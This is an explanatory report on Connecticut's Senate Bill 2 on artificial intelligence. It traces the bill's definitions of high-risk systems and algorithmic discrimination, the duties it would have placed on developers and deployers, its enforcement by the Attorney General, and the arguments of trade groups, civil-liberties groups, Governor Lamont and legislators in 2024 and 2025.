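# Industry and Civil-Society Positions on Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 on Artificial Intelligence, 2024 and 2025

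## What Senate Bill 2 would have required

Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence," would have regulated artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. State senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford who co-chaired the General Law Committee, wrote it. The Senate passed one version in April 2024 and another in May 2025. Both died in the House, amid opposition from Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat.

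Trade groups objected from the first hearing. CCIA (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, raised concerns on behalf of technology firms, and the Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) did so for hospitals. Consumer and civil-liberties groups mostly wanted the bill or a stronger one. Consumer Reports commended lawmakers in 2024 for taking up the issue and asked them to strengthen the text. EPIC (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the following year's version "a significant step toward protecting Connecticut residents." A law eventually passed, and the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) credits it jointly to Lamont, Attorney General William Tong and Maroney. SB 2 would have required considerably more than this law,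 whose hiring rules, as the lawyers Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out, rely on disclosure and do not require risk assessments.

### The working group behind the bill

The bill grew out of a June 2023 law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), or Public Act 23-16. Most of that act concerned the government's own use of AI. From February 2024, state agencies had to assess whether an AI system would discriminate unlawfully before they started using it. For the private sector, the act only created an AI Working Group to assess the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights," a federal statement of principles, and to recommend how Connecticut might regulate companies on that basis.

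Ten of the group's 21 members could vote. The act set aside four of those ten seats for representatives of industries that develop or use AI and their trade associations, two for academics, and two for members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering. It reserved no voting seat for a consumer, labor or civil-rights group. The Attorney General and other officials were nonvoting members.

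The working group met seven times and produced a 255-page report in early 2024. According to CT Mirror (2024), a nonprofit news outlet, members agreed that the state should use more AI itself, train workers in it, and act against election deepfakes and non-consensual sexual images. On regulation, they agreed in general terms that any Connecticut law should align with global standards and that companies that create or distribute AI models should answer for content made with them. They did not agree on rules for how private companies develop and use AI, according to *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) from the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA). CBIA objected to those rules, so its account is not neutral. But Christopher Gilrein of the technology trade group TechNet, who had served on the working group, told lawmakers much the same, and nothing in CT Mirror's summary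 of the recommendations resembles the duties later included in the bill.

Maroney had outlined those duties before the report came out. In late 2023 he told the Hartford Business Journal (*Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*) that developers and employers would "self-certify that they had done the testing," and that the Attorney General would enforce the requirements. He worked out the framework with a bipartisan group of legislators from other states (CBIA, *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House*, 2024). He told CT Mirror that legislators would "have to come back and tweak it every year."

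### Whom and what the bill covered

The Connecticut General Assembly filed the first full text, the 37-page *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on February 21, 2024, eight days before the public hearing. Its regulatory half, sections 1 to 7, depended on the term *consequential decision*, defined as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a consumer's access to certain things, or on their availability, cost or terms. These included employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services, criminal justice, government services and essential goods. "Consumer" meant any resident of the state, including job applicants.

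A *high-risk AI system* was one that makes a consequential decision or is "a controlling factor" in making it. The text did not define "controlling factor," and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties nonprofit, thought the phrase would let companies exempt themselves. It argued that vendors almost always describe such tools as aids to human judgment, and that employers always say a person makes the final decision. An employer could have a recruiter approve the tool's scores without scrutiny, conclude that the law did not apply, and tell nobody that the tool existed. This was a serious flaw because, although a court might well have found that scores recruiters never overrule are "controlling," a case could hardly begin while applicants and the state did not know about the tool. Amendments that spring changed the test to "substantial factor."

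The bill defined *algorithmic discrimination* as any condition in which an automated decision tool "materially increases the risk of any unjustified differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait. Protected traits included race, sex, age, disability, religion, veteran status, limited proficiency in English and any other classification that state law protects. The word "impact" extended the definition to rules that look neutral but screen out one group more than another. The definition did not require intent or proof that a particular person had, for example, lost a job, because a material increase in risk was enough.

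The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that neither the bill nor existing discrimination law defined "unjustified," so courts would have had to work out what it meant. The group wanted the bill to use the state's existing definition of a discriminatory practice. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) moved in that direction by replacing "unjustified" with "unlawful."

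The bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination had a second gap. It relied on the term "automated decision tool," which meant a product that someone had specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, for consequential decisions. Under a literal reading, an employer who pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and let it pick the interviewees would have been using a high-risk system, but any bias in the results would not have counted as algorithmic discrimination.

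A *developer* was any person or company doing business in Connecticut that built, or "intentionally and substantially" modified, a high-risk or generative AI system. A *deployer* was anyone doing business there who used one. A company could be both. For example, an employer that deliberately altered a purchased tool in a way that might create a new discrimination risk would also have become a developer.

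### A résumé-screening tool, step by step

Under the February 2024 text, software that scores résumés and rejects the low scorers before any recruiter reads them would have been high-risk under any interpretation of the bill, because it makes the decision for those applicants. If a company in Hartford bought such software, the vendor would have been the developer and the company would have been the deployer. Their duties would have begun on July 1, 2025.

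Before supplying the tool, the vendor must give the company a statement of the tool's intended uses and documentation of its known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including discrimination risks. The documentation must also describe the type of data used in training, how the vendor tested performance and checked its data for bias, and what it did to reduce the risks it found. To the extent technically feasible, the vendor must provide any other information it holds that the company reasonably needs for its own assessment. It must also publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sells and how it manages their risks. A large exception allows the vendor to withhold trade secrets and "other confidential or proprietary information," so an employer trying to learn why a tool favors certain résumés could be refused an answer.

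Before using the tool, the company would then have needed a risk management policy setting out the principles, processes and staff it would use to "identify, document and eliminate" discrimination risks. The policy would have had to be reasonable in light of the company's size and complexity and of a recognized framework. That framework could be the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, another nationally or internationally recognized framework, or one chosen by the Attorney General. CBIA described a stricter rule to its members, saying that the policy would have to follow the NIST framework or one chosen by the Attorney General. One policy could have covered several systems.

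Next comes the impact assessment, which the company can write itself or hire someone to write. It sets out:

- the tool's purpose, intended uses and benefits;
- any known or foreseeable discrimination risks, and the steps taken to eliminate them;
- the data that goes in and the outputs that come out, plus any data the company used to customize the tool;
- the measures of performance and the tool's known limitations;
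- what the company tells applicants, and how it monitors the tool once in use.

The company would have had to complete a new assessment within 90 days after a substantial modification became available, and keep its records for at least three years after it last deployed the tool. An assessment completed under another law would have counted if it was reasonably similar. The company would also have had to check at least once a year that the tool was not causing algorithmic discrimination.

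The bill would have required the company's policy to include a process for eliminating risks, and the company would have owed a general duty of care. But no clause required an employer to stop using a tool with a known problem, such as bias, until it had dealt with the problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology slightly overstated this gap when it objected that "nothing in the bill" required developers or deployers to resolve the risks they found.

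The company must tell applicants about the tool by the time it uses it on them. The notice must give the tool's purpose, the nature of the decision, the company's contact details and a plain-language description of the tool, including what part people play. This text gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation or an appeal. The version that the Senate passed in April added both, along with a right to correct wrong personal data, according to *Setting the Stage* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The company must also keep a public statement of the types of high-risk systems it uses and how it manages their discrimination risks.

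If the annual review had found that the software was rejecting applicants over 50 at a much higher rate than equally qualified younger ones, the company would have had 90 days from the discovery to notify the Attorney General. If the company had also informed the vendor, the vendor would have had 90 days to disclose the risk to the Attorney General and to every other customer it knew to be using the tool. Neither duty would have required anyone to tell the rejected applicants.

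### Generative AI and chatbots

Sections 4 and 5 went well beyond hiring and lending. From January 2026, developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) would have had to use reasonable care to protect against a broad set of foreseeable harms, including deceptive trade practices, infringement of intellectual property, and emotional or reputational injuries for which state law already gave a remedy. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to ensure that the models reached "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability and safety, unless they released the models openly. The bill gave no measure of "appropriate." A separate rule would have required businesses to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

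### How enforcement would have worked

Beyond its specific procedures, the bill would have imposed a general duty of *reasonable care* on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. They would have had to take reasonable precautions against algorithmic discrimination if they knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A company that followed the procedures would have earned a *rebuttable presumption*: in a case brought by the Attorney General, the court would have assumed that the company had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. To earn the presumption, the Hartford employer would have needed the policy, the impact assessment, the annual review and the notice to applicants. Even then, if the assessment had flagged the older applicants' scores and managers had carried on regardless, the state would have had a good argument that the employer had not used reasonable care.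 A company that skipped a procedure would have lost the presumption and committed a separate violation.

Only the Attorney General could have enforced these sections. From July 2025 through June 2026, if the office judged that a company could still fix a violation, it would have had to send a notice of violation and wait 60 days before suing. After that period, the Attorney General could have decided whether to give a company the chance to fix a violation, based on factors such as the number of violations, the size of the company and the likelihood of injury to the public.

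The bill also included a defense with no end date. To use it, a company had to run a program that complied with the NIST framework or a comparable one, and had to find the violation itself through user feedback, internal review or deliberate attempts to make the system fail. It also had to cure the violation within 60 days and send the Attorney General evidence that it had mitigated any harm. The Hartford employer would have had to fix any discrimination within 60 days to get this protection, although it had 90 days to report it.

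The bill classed breaches of these sections as unfair trade practices and set no fines of its own. Under *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 42-110o*, the Attorney General can seek up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known it was breaking the law. The bill left open whether a tool that wrongly rejected 400 people had produced one violation or 400, which mattered more to an employer's potential liability than the $5,000 maximum.

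The rejected applicants could not sue under the bill, which ruled out a private right of action and also made section 42-110g inapplicable. That section, in the Connecticut General Statutes' *Chapter 735a* (2014), allows private damages suits over unfair trade practices. Older discrimination law stayed in force. Rice, in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, a Future of Privacy Forum summary of the April version, stresses that the presumption gave no protection against the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which enforces that law. The February wording has the same effect, because it confined the presumption to cases brought by the Attorney General.

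### Training, computing power and deepfakes

The other half of the bill dealt mainly with education, economic development and government use of AI. Charter Oak State College would have hosted a "Connecticut Citizens AI Academy" with free-standing online courses and certificates, and the community colleges would have offered certificates in writing prompts for AI systems and in using AI to market and run a small business. State workforce programs would have added AI training. The Department of Economic and Community Development would have had until the end of 2024 to plan high-performance computing services for local businesses and researchers, set up a secure computing cluster for them, and hold an AI symposium. State agencies would have had to study how generative AI could make their work more efficient.

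Two criminal provisions were based on points the working group had agreed on. One extended the existing offense of spreading intimate images without consent to cover images wholly or partly generated by a computer. The other prohibited deceptive AI-generated media about candidates in the 90 days before an election, unless the media carried a disclaimer.

Business groups liked much of this and had helped shape it. CBIA and the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering had surveyed more than 2,000 small businesses about AI, and CBIA said the bill's computing and training sections adopted its recommendations. At the February hearing, CBIA strongly supported those sections but warned that sections 1 to 7 "could chill AI innovation in our state." Because Maroney had put everything in one bill, a House member who wanted the AI academy without the new duties on employers would have needed an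 amendment to separate them, and the House never called the bill for a vote in 2024.

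## The 2024 bill: calls for delay, calls for stronger rules and the veto threat

At the General Law Committee's hearing on February 29, 2024, technology lobbyists and a civil-liberties group both told lawmakers to consider waiting. The lobbyists thought sections 1 to 7, the part that regulated companies, went too far. *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024) instead raises the concern that these sections would undermine protections Connecticut residents already had.

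### Business and hospital objections

Christopher Gilrein of TechNet wanted the committee to hold sections 1 to 7 until the next session. He said federal agencies were already working on transparency, explainability and bias under a White House executive order, and the Working Group had recommended that Connecticut align its actions with national and global standards. He argued that a state that moved first might "inadvertently adopt standards that are out of step" and become less competitive. This argument's strength depends on when the federal work would have finished, and a one-session delay left open what Connecticut should do if that work was still unfinished. Gilrein also objected to "a strict duty of care." In liability law, "strict" usually means that a company is liable for harm however careful it was, but SB 2 required only reasonable care.

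Other business groups made only general points. Andrew Kingman, counsel with the State Privacy & Security Coalition, asked lawmakers to bring the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. CBIA warned of a chill on innovation and wanted a framework that built on best practices from around the world. In CBIA's account of the hearing, neither group named a clause that a company would be unable to follow.

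The Connecticut Hospital Association asked for an exemption for health care providers, their technology vendors and health research. It said that the bill "essentially gives the Office of the Attorney General pre-approval powers" over technology, which was an exaggeration. The February text let the Attorney General demand a company's documents relevant to an investigation, but nobody needed the office's approval before using a system.

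The association had a better point about demographic data. Federal certification rules require clinical decision software to use such data, often for sound medical reasons, and the bill did not make clear when this would become discrimination. The association also had reason to ask whether SB 2 covered tools that predict which patients will miss appointments, because a clinic might use those predictions to decide who gets a slot, which could affect access to care.

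### CCIA on intent and misuse

CCIA (2024) welcomed the bill's risk-based approach and said the section on AI-generated intimate images could be a model for other states. It objected mainly to broad definitions, which might cover low-risk uses such as spell-check, and to liability, which it wanted to limit to "those who intentionally deceive, harm, or commit otherwise illegal acts."

CCIA distinguished between the developer that builds a system, the deployer that applies it to a task, and the user who operates it. It argued that any of them might be responsible for a bad outcome, depending on the circumstances, and that a user might cause harm without the developer or deployer knowing. CCIA therefore proposed an explicit carveout for general-purpose systems, under which developers and deployers would not be liable for what users did if the developers and deployers had met the bill's requirements.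 It pointed to a similar proposal in Utah.

The reasonable-care standard already dealt with part of this concern, because it required developers to guard only against known or reasonably foreseeable risks. But a developer can foresee a kind of misuse without knowing of any particular case. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot, for example, can expect some employers to ask it to rank job applicants. The carveout would have protected a developer that had completed its paperwork from any claim over those employers' conduct, whereas under the bill's rebuttable presumption the Attorney General could still have tried to prove that the developer had been careless.

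Extending the carveout to deployers would have created another problem, because the bill had no separate category for users. An employer that used a chatbot to rank job applicants was the deployer, but it might have argued that its recruiter was the "user".

Limiting liability to intentional acts would have changed the bill far more. If "intentionally" governs CCIA's whole phrase, companies would not have been liable for unintended discrimination, which was the bill's main target. Maroney often cited examples like a hiring algorithm that Amazon built in 2014. He told Connecticut Public (2025) that because most of Amazon's technologists were men, the algorithm predicted that the company wanted to hire men and did not recommend women. This could happen without anyone at Amazon intending it. Federal employment law does not require intent in such cases. CDT testified that a worker can bring a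 case by showing that a selection practice has an adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An intent requirement would therefore have made SB 2 weaker than the law that already applied to written hiring tests.

CCIA's phrase can also be read more mildly, with "otherwise illegal acts" including unintentional discrimination. Under that reading, companies would have remained liable for breaking existing law but would have had no duty to check for such discrimination beforehand. CCIA did not say which reading it intended, and elsewhere in its letter it asked only that liability be limited "to instances that cause harm."

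### CDT's case for a stronger bill

CDT preferred a delay, of a few months or a whole session, to a bill that confused or undermined existing civil-rights, consumer and labor law. Much of its case concerned the "controlling factor" test. Besides employers whose recruiters approve every score, CDT was concerned about vendors. It argued that the maker of a résumé-screening tool could claim to be exempt by stating in its marketing materials that the tool was not meant to control any decision. CDT said existing civil-rights law generally does not allow such an exemption, because it covers any decision that an unlawful factor influenced.

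CDT also had some evidence from New York City, where a law on AI in hiring similarly covers only tools with a dominant effect on the decision. Researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found few companies carrying out the audits or making the disclosures it requires. This fits CDT's argument, although weak enforcement could also explain it. CDT asked Connecticut to cover any tool that "makes, or assists in making," a consequential decision.

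CDT objected to the term "algorithmic discrimination" for reasons beyond the undefined word "unjustified." Courts had interpreted the existing discrimination laws over many years, and a new definition might lead a court to judge a rejection by software under a different standard from a rejection by a manager. The law would also give the impression that discrimination by a machine deserved special treatment. CDT proposed using "unlawful discrimination" instead, as state law already defined it. Even with that change, the bill would have added to existing law by requiring companies to look for foreseeable risks before anyone complained.

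SB 2 would have accepted one impact assessment for a "comparable" set of systems. Under federal rules, an employer that defends a hiring test with a study of a different job must show that the two jobs are "substantially the same" in all major work behaviors. An employer could therefore have met SB 2's requirements with an assessment too general to defend the same tool in a discrimination case. CDT wanted a separate assessment for each system and setting, written by independent auditors.

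CDT also drafted a clause to address its complaint that companies did not have to fix the risks they found. Under the clause, an employer whose assessment found a risk of discrimination could not have used the tool until it had mitigated the risk. This would have protected applicants more firmly than the bill's general duty of care, which left an employer to decide what was reasonable and defend the decision later. But the clause set no minimum level of risk, so even a trivial risk might have kept a tool out of use.

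CDT wanted the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil-rights agency, to enforce the duties on deployers, partly because human-rights law also lets individuals sue. It considered the Attorney General's office too general and too likely to be overburdened. It also asked lawmakers to delete the rebuttable presumption and the cure period, which it called a "free bite at the apple" for companies that broke the law.

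Consumer Reports agreed that people needed a private right of action and explanations specific enough to reveal mistakes in their data. It also noted that the February text placed a broader duty of care on developers of generative AI than on developers of tools that make decisions about people, and asked for the broader duty to cover both.

After the bill died, CBIA wrote that sections 1 to 7 "drew widespread concern from industry, consumer advocates, lawmakers," the state's economic development department and Lamont. The statement was accurate but could mislead, because the consumer advocates mostly wanted those sections to be stronger.

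### What changed before the Senate vote

The General Law Committee unanimously approved a revised bill on March 12. According to CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024), the revision let the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities and the Department of Consumer Protection enforce the rules alongside the Attorney General. CDT had asked for the commission's involvement, but the revised text from the Connecticut General Assembly also extended the rebuttable presumption to cases that the commission brought under the new duty. The committee also protected employers by letting them withhold "other confidential or proprietary information," whereas the February bill had let them withhold only trade secrets. CDT wanted to remove this added exception even for developers.

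On April 17, about five weeks after the commission gained its new role, the Senate adopted an amendment that made the Attorney General the sole enforcer again. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) calls this "a major positive change" because complaints to the commission had amounted to "a back-door private right of action." The amendment also narrowed the reporting duty, so that companies would have to notify the Attorney General when they discovered that a system had caused discrimination, but no longer when this was only reasonably likely. That gave companies less reason to investigate suspicious patterns, since only a confirmed finding would trigger the duty.

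The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill 29 to 6 on April 22, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). Two days later the Senate amended it again and passed it 24 to 12, with every Republican opposed. The table compares the February text with the version that passed.

| Subject | February text | Version the Senate passed |
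|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Make, or are a "controlling factor" in, a consequential decision | Make, or are a "substantial factor" in, a consequential decision |
| Start of the main duties | July 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 |
| Rights after an adverse decision | None | Explanation, correction of data, and appeal, with human review if technically feasible |
| Impact assessments | For new systems and after substantial modifications | Also every year |
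| Small deployers | No exemption | Some exempt from the risk policy and impact assessment |
| Generative AI | Developers owe reasonable care against a broad set of harms | Developers label synthetic content; a new working group studies further rules |

Consumer and civil-liberties groups did best on coverage and individual rights. According to Rice, whose summary is the basis for most of the right-hand column, the new definition described a substantial factor as one that "assists in making, and is capable of altering the outcome of," a decision. This came close to CDT's wording. A score that a recruiter approves without scrutiny can alter who gets an interview, so the employer could no longer avoid the law by saying that the recruiter made the decision. The definition also covered any system that played this role "when deployed." The March text had covered only products specifically developed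 and marketed, or modified, for such decisions, which would have excluded an employer's use of an ordinary chatbot.

CDT also requested the rights to an explanation and to correct data. It proposed a right to opt out as well, but the passed version only required companies to tell people about an existing opt-out right under the state's data privacy law, which applied to "solely automated decisions." That right might not have covered the résumé tool if a recruiter gave even cursory approval.

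Industry obtained a later start date, a narrower reporting duty and enforcement by the Attorney General alone. The Senate also removed "essential goods and services" from the list of consequential decisions. Rice's summary does not mention CCIA's carveout, but it also omits the broad duty of care on generative AI developers, which had been the most likely source of liability for what users did with a general-purpose system. Before the February hearing, Consumer Reports had asked lawmakers to extend this duty to other developers, but they removed it instead.

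Consumer Reports' *Connecticut’s landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate* welcomes the vote but lists several unmet requests. Companies could still assess their own systems and withhold "confidential and proprietary" information, and might count on an under-resourced Attorney General seldom acting. The group also wanted the bill to restore a requirement that companies tell people, before a decision, what personal information a tool considers and why it is relevant. Rice does list a notice before use, covering the tool's purpose and data sources, so the complaint was probably about how much detail the notice had to contain.

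### Supporters and opponents in the last two weeks

The technology industry was divided over the bill. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* reports that by the day of the Senate vote, Microsoft and IBM favored it and, according to Maroney, Google had moved from opposed to neutral. At an April 22 event held by Maroney and other senators, Matthew Wallace, chief executive of the technology company VRSIM, said his business liked the certainty of clear requirements and that regulation would "foster growth, not impede it." Kevin Carr, who ran the National Coordination Center, described health care innovators who moved ahead without clinical advisers to test their algorithms. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats, Business Leaders, Students Advocate For Senate Bill 2’s Advances* (2024) also quotes Naja Bennett of LiveGirl, a nonprofit for young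 women leaders, who spoke in support of the deepfake provisions rather than the duties on employers.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents more than 1,000 companies, opposed the bill. It wanted national rules and said that SB 2's "ambiguous standards" could expose developers to unwarranted liability and force them to reveal confidential information. The confidentiality claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's exceptions. CTA also warned that states with similarly broad AI laws would score lower in its 2025 ranking of state innovation. A lower score for Connecticut would reflect CTA's opinion of the law and would not be evidence that innovation there had suffered.

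CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) focuses on small employers. The bill the Senate passed exempted a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees if it did not use its own data to train the system. CBIA argued that the exemption would not help a small employer who bought hiring software "off-the-shelf," because the software would need fine-tuning with the employer's data. But CBIA had also said that these employers used such systems without modification, and reading applicants' résumés is different from training on them. Its better point was that the bill left "training" undefined, so a small firm could not be sure it qualified. CBIA described the exemption as covering all the reporting duties and enforcement, whereas Rice says that small firms would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notices and the new rights.

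CBIA also feared that start-ups would choose other northeastern states, none of which had proposed a similar law. It reported that business and economic development leaders wanted SB 2 to take effect only once a critical mass of surrounding states had adopted similar rules. This would have removed any disadvantage relative to those states, but if each of them had set the same condition, none of the laws would have taken effect.

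On April 30 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat, urging the House not to take up SB 2 that term. It cited an estimate that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and its own finding that nearly a quarter of U.S. small businesses already used AI. It also said that a significant number of small companies were avoiding AI because of legal or compliance worries. These figures suggest that badly designed regulation could be costly, but the letter did not estimate the cost of SB 2 or identify any provision that would cause it.

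### Ritter, Lamont and the end of the bill

The week before the Senate vote, Ritter warned Maroney that he probably would not call the bill for a House vote unless Maroney addressed the administration's concerns about the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed the bill and offered a compromise. On April 22, Lamont's office said that the governor remained worried about AI as "a fast moving space" and that the state should not "stymie innovation," but the Senate voted anyway. Ritter told Connecticut Public, "We're stuck between him and the governor." He now seemed open to a House vote unless the administration said outright that Lamont would veto the bill.

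Lamont threatened to veto the bill on or shortly before May 7, the day before the session ended. Newsday (2024) reported that he feared the bill might stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier. Lazzaro (2024), in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*, reported that he opposed a state-by-state approach. He preferred to work with a consortium of other states. Maroney shared that aim, and according to Government Technology he has led efforts to bring together representatives from all the states. The two men disagreed about whether Connecticut should legislate before the others were ready. Lamont had less reason to fear being an outlier than he had in February, because Colorado was close to passing a nearly identical bill, but he still had some reason to fear it within the Northeast.

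It is unclear whether the trade groups persuaded Lamont. His arguments were similar to theirs, but he may already have thought much as they did. He was a former businessman, and his own economic development department had concerns about the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent him a copy of its letter, but his office had stated its objections eight days before that letter, so the letter cannot explain them, though it might have made him firmer. Neither CBIA nor Newsday attributed the veto threat to lobbying.

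The veto threat's effect on the House is much better documented. Maroney said on May 7 that the bill would not advance, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributes the stall to the standoff between Ritter and Lamont. The House adjourned the next day without voting on the bill. Maroney planned to return in 2025 with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition," according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*.

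## The 2025 hearing: compliance costs, existing law and exemptions

Maroney's 2025 bill kept the central duties of the version the Senate had passed: reasonable care, impact assessments, and notices and explanations for the people affected. These duties would have begun on October 1, 2026, and only the Attorney General could have enforced them. The text before the General Law Committee at its February 26 hearing covered more companies and products than the earlier version but weakened some protections.

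### Broader reach, weaker protections

The 2025 text of Senate Bill 2 added a third role, the *integrator*, for a company that builds another firm's high-risk system into its own product without substantially modifying it. For example, a payroll company that added another firm's résumé scorer to its software would have had to use reasonable care and have a contract with the scorer's developer stating which of them would supply the required documentation.

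The bill also covered developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, even if nobody used the models for consequential decisions. It would have required them to document how they trained and tested a model and where its data came from, review that documentation every year, and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-source models and models for internal use were largely exempt.

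These additions help explain why Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) called the bill "significantly more expansive" than the one the Senate had passed, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the committee's summary of the testimony. In 2024, FPF had called SB 2 "a groundbreaking step towards comprehensive AI regulation," but it now wanted a more targeted bill that borrowed from legislation in Colorado and Virginia. By April 22, FPF had also stopped helping to run the multistate group of AI policymakers, which Maroney said was "on pause," according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

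The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information (CCFOI), an open-government group, testified that the new bill "weakens protections on consumers and limits transparency." CCFOI and FPF were both right, because CCFOI was judging how much the bill would make companies reveal, while FPF was judging how many technologies it covered. CCFOI objected in particular to a new threshold that would have required companies to report discrimination to the Attorney General only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers.

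Under that rule, an employer whose tool had unlawfully rejected 400 people would not have had to report it. If three such employers had used the same tool, it would have harmed 1,200 people, and none of the employers would have had to report the harm. The vendor would have had to report the total if it discovered the harm through its own testing, but Workday, which sells human-resources software, told the committee that developers often cannot see customers' data once a system is in use.

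CCFOI also preferred the 2024 definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered a material increase in the risk of unfair treatment. The 2025 definition required the use of a system to result in unlawful treatment or impact. The duty of reasonable care still covered foreseeable risks, so this change mattered more for reporting than for prevention.

### The cost of compliance

Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that complying with SB 2 would cost about $224 million in Connecticut. Her testimony explained the calculation, but the Connecticut General Assembly's committee report gives only the total. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many businesses it covers. It would average $22,400 per business for 10,000 businesses, but $2,240 for 100,000. Readers would also need to know whether the figure is annual and whether it includes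 work that banks and insurers already do for their regulators. A compliance estimate also leaves out benefits, such as the lawsuits an employer avoids by catching a biased tool early.

CBIA lobbyist Chris Davis told the committee that the bill would burden small businesses in particular, and CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* objects that companies would have to repeat their impact assessments every year, whether or not a system had changed. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) proposed requiring a new assessment only after a substantial modification. This would have saved money with fairly little added risk to applicants, because the bill's separate annual check for discrimination would have remained. Even unchanged software needs that check, since a different pool of applicants can expose a bias that earlier ones did not.

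CBIA wanted an exemption for small businesses. So did the Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than 550 companies (Olander, 2025, *Senate Bill 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*). The 2025 text had dropped the 2024 exemption for some small employers and instead let a deployer of any size transfer duties such as the risk policy and impact assessment to the developer by contract.

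Small employers might have struggled to use this option, the bill's main relief for them, because the vendor had to agree and could charge for it. Vendors might not have wanted to agree. Workday opposed such arrangements, arguing that it was ineffective to make developers carry all the responsibility. The system also had to keep "learning based on a broad range of data sources," so a tool that stayed the same after purchase might not have qualified.

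Some small firms supported the bill and thought its duties manageable. Matthew Wallace of VRSim, who had also backed the 2024 bill, said that his company already included AI testing in its development costs, and that SB 2 limited the extra cost by requiring tests only for bias. His colleague David Zboray argued that without clear rules, small firms would lose the AI market to "a handful of tech giants." Rock Vitale, the founder of soEasie.com, supported impact testing but wanted a small-business exemption. However, Wallace also wanted the state funding and computing support in the bill, and VRSim's experience is weak evidence of how the duties would affect an employer that buys software and has no technical staff.

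### Whether existing law was enough

Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's commissioner of economic and community development, testified that Connecticut's discrimination laws already covered AI and that new ones would have a "chilling effect." He cited the economic costs of past attempts to ban technologies. CT Mirror reports that he also thought it too early for a state with 1% of the U.S. population to act when no other state in the region had done so. He preferred a regional approach and supported the bill's economic development sections.

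SB 2 would not have banned any technology, so the historical comparison is weak. O'Keefe also feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply. But the bill applied to anyone "doing business in this state," so a company that moved to New York would still have been covered if it kept hiring or selling in Connecticut. Some companies might have stopped offering a product in Connecticut or chosen to expand elsewhere, but O'Keefe did not estimate how many.

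The case for waiting for Congress had weakened since 2024. Senate President Martin Looney said that Donald Trump's election had made federal action impossible for four years, and O'Keefe did not disagree. Speaker Ritter remained unconvinced that enough states had acted, saying "Colorado's not enough."

Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, made a similar argument for the R Street Institute, which promotes free markets and limited government. He said that any algorithmic discrimination was "already flatly illegal" and that lawmakers should enforce existing laws first, then fill any gaps they found. He compared SB 2 to European regulation, noting that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and only two were European. Those figures are poor evidence about rules like SB 2, because Europe had fallen behind long before its AI Act began to apply.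 Thierer also described the harms as hypothetical. Miller (2025), in *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes*, reports that Maroney replied, "We are looking at actual harms," and gave examples of AI tools discriminating in housing.

TechNet took much the same position as O'Keefe. Miller quotes its lobbyist, Christopher Gilrein, as wanting to "leverage existing laws and frameworks" and to avoid "overburdening a nascent industry" or forcing companies to reveal proprietary information. The committee report lists no testimony from CCIA, which had opposed much of the 2024 bill.

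The administration's alternative, Lamont's own SB 1249, would have created a venture fund for AI start-ups, among other programs, and amended the state's unfair trade practices law to clarify that using AI was no defense to a discrimination claim. Individuals can sue under that law, but SB 2 would not have let them sue to enforce the duties it created. On April 22 Maroney said that Lamont still opposed SB 2 as written but that they might find "a middle ground," Privacy Daily reported.

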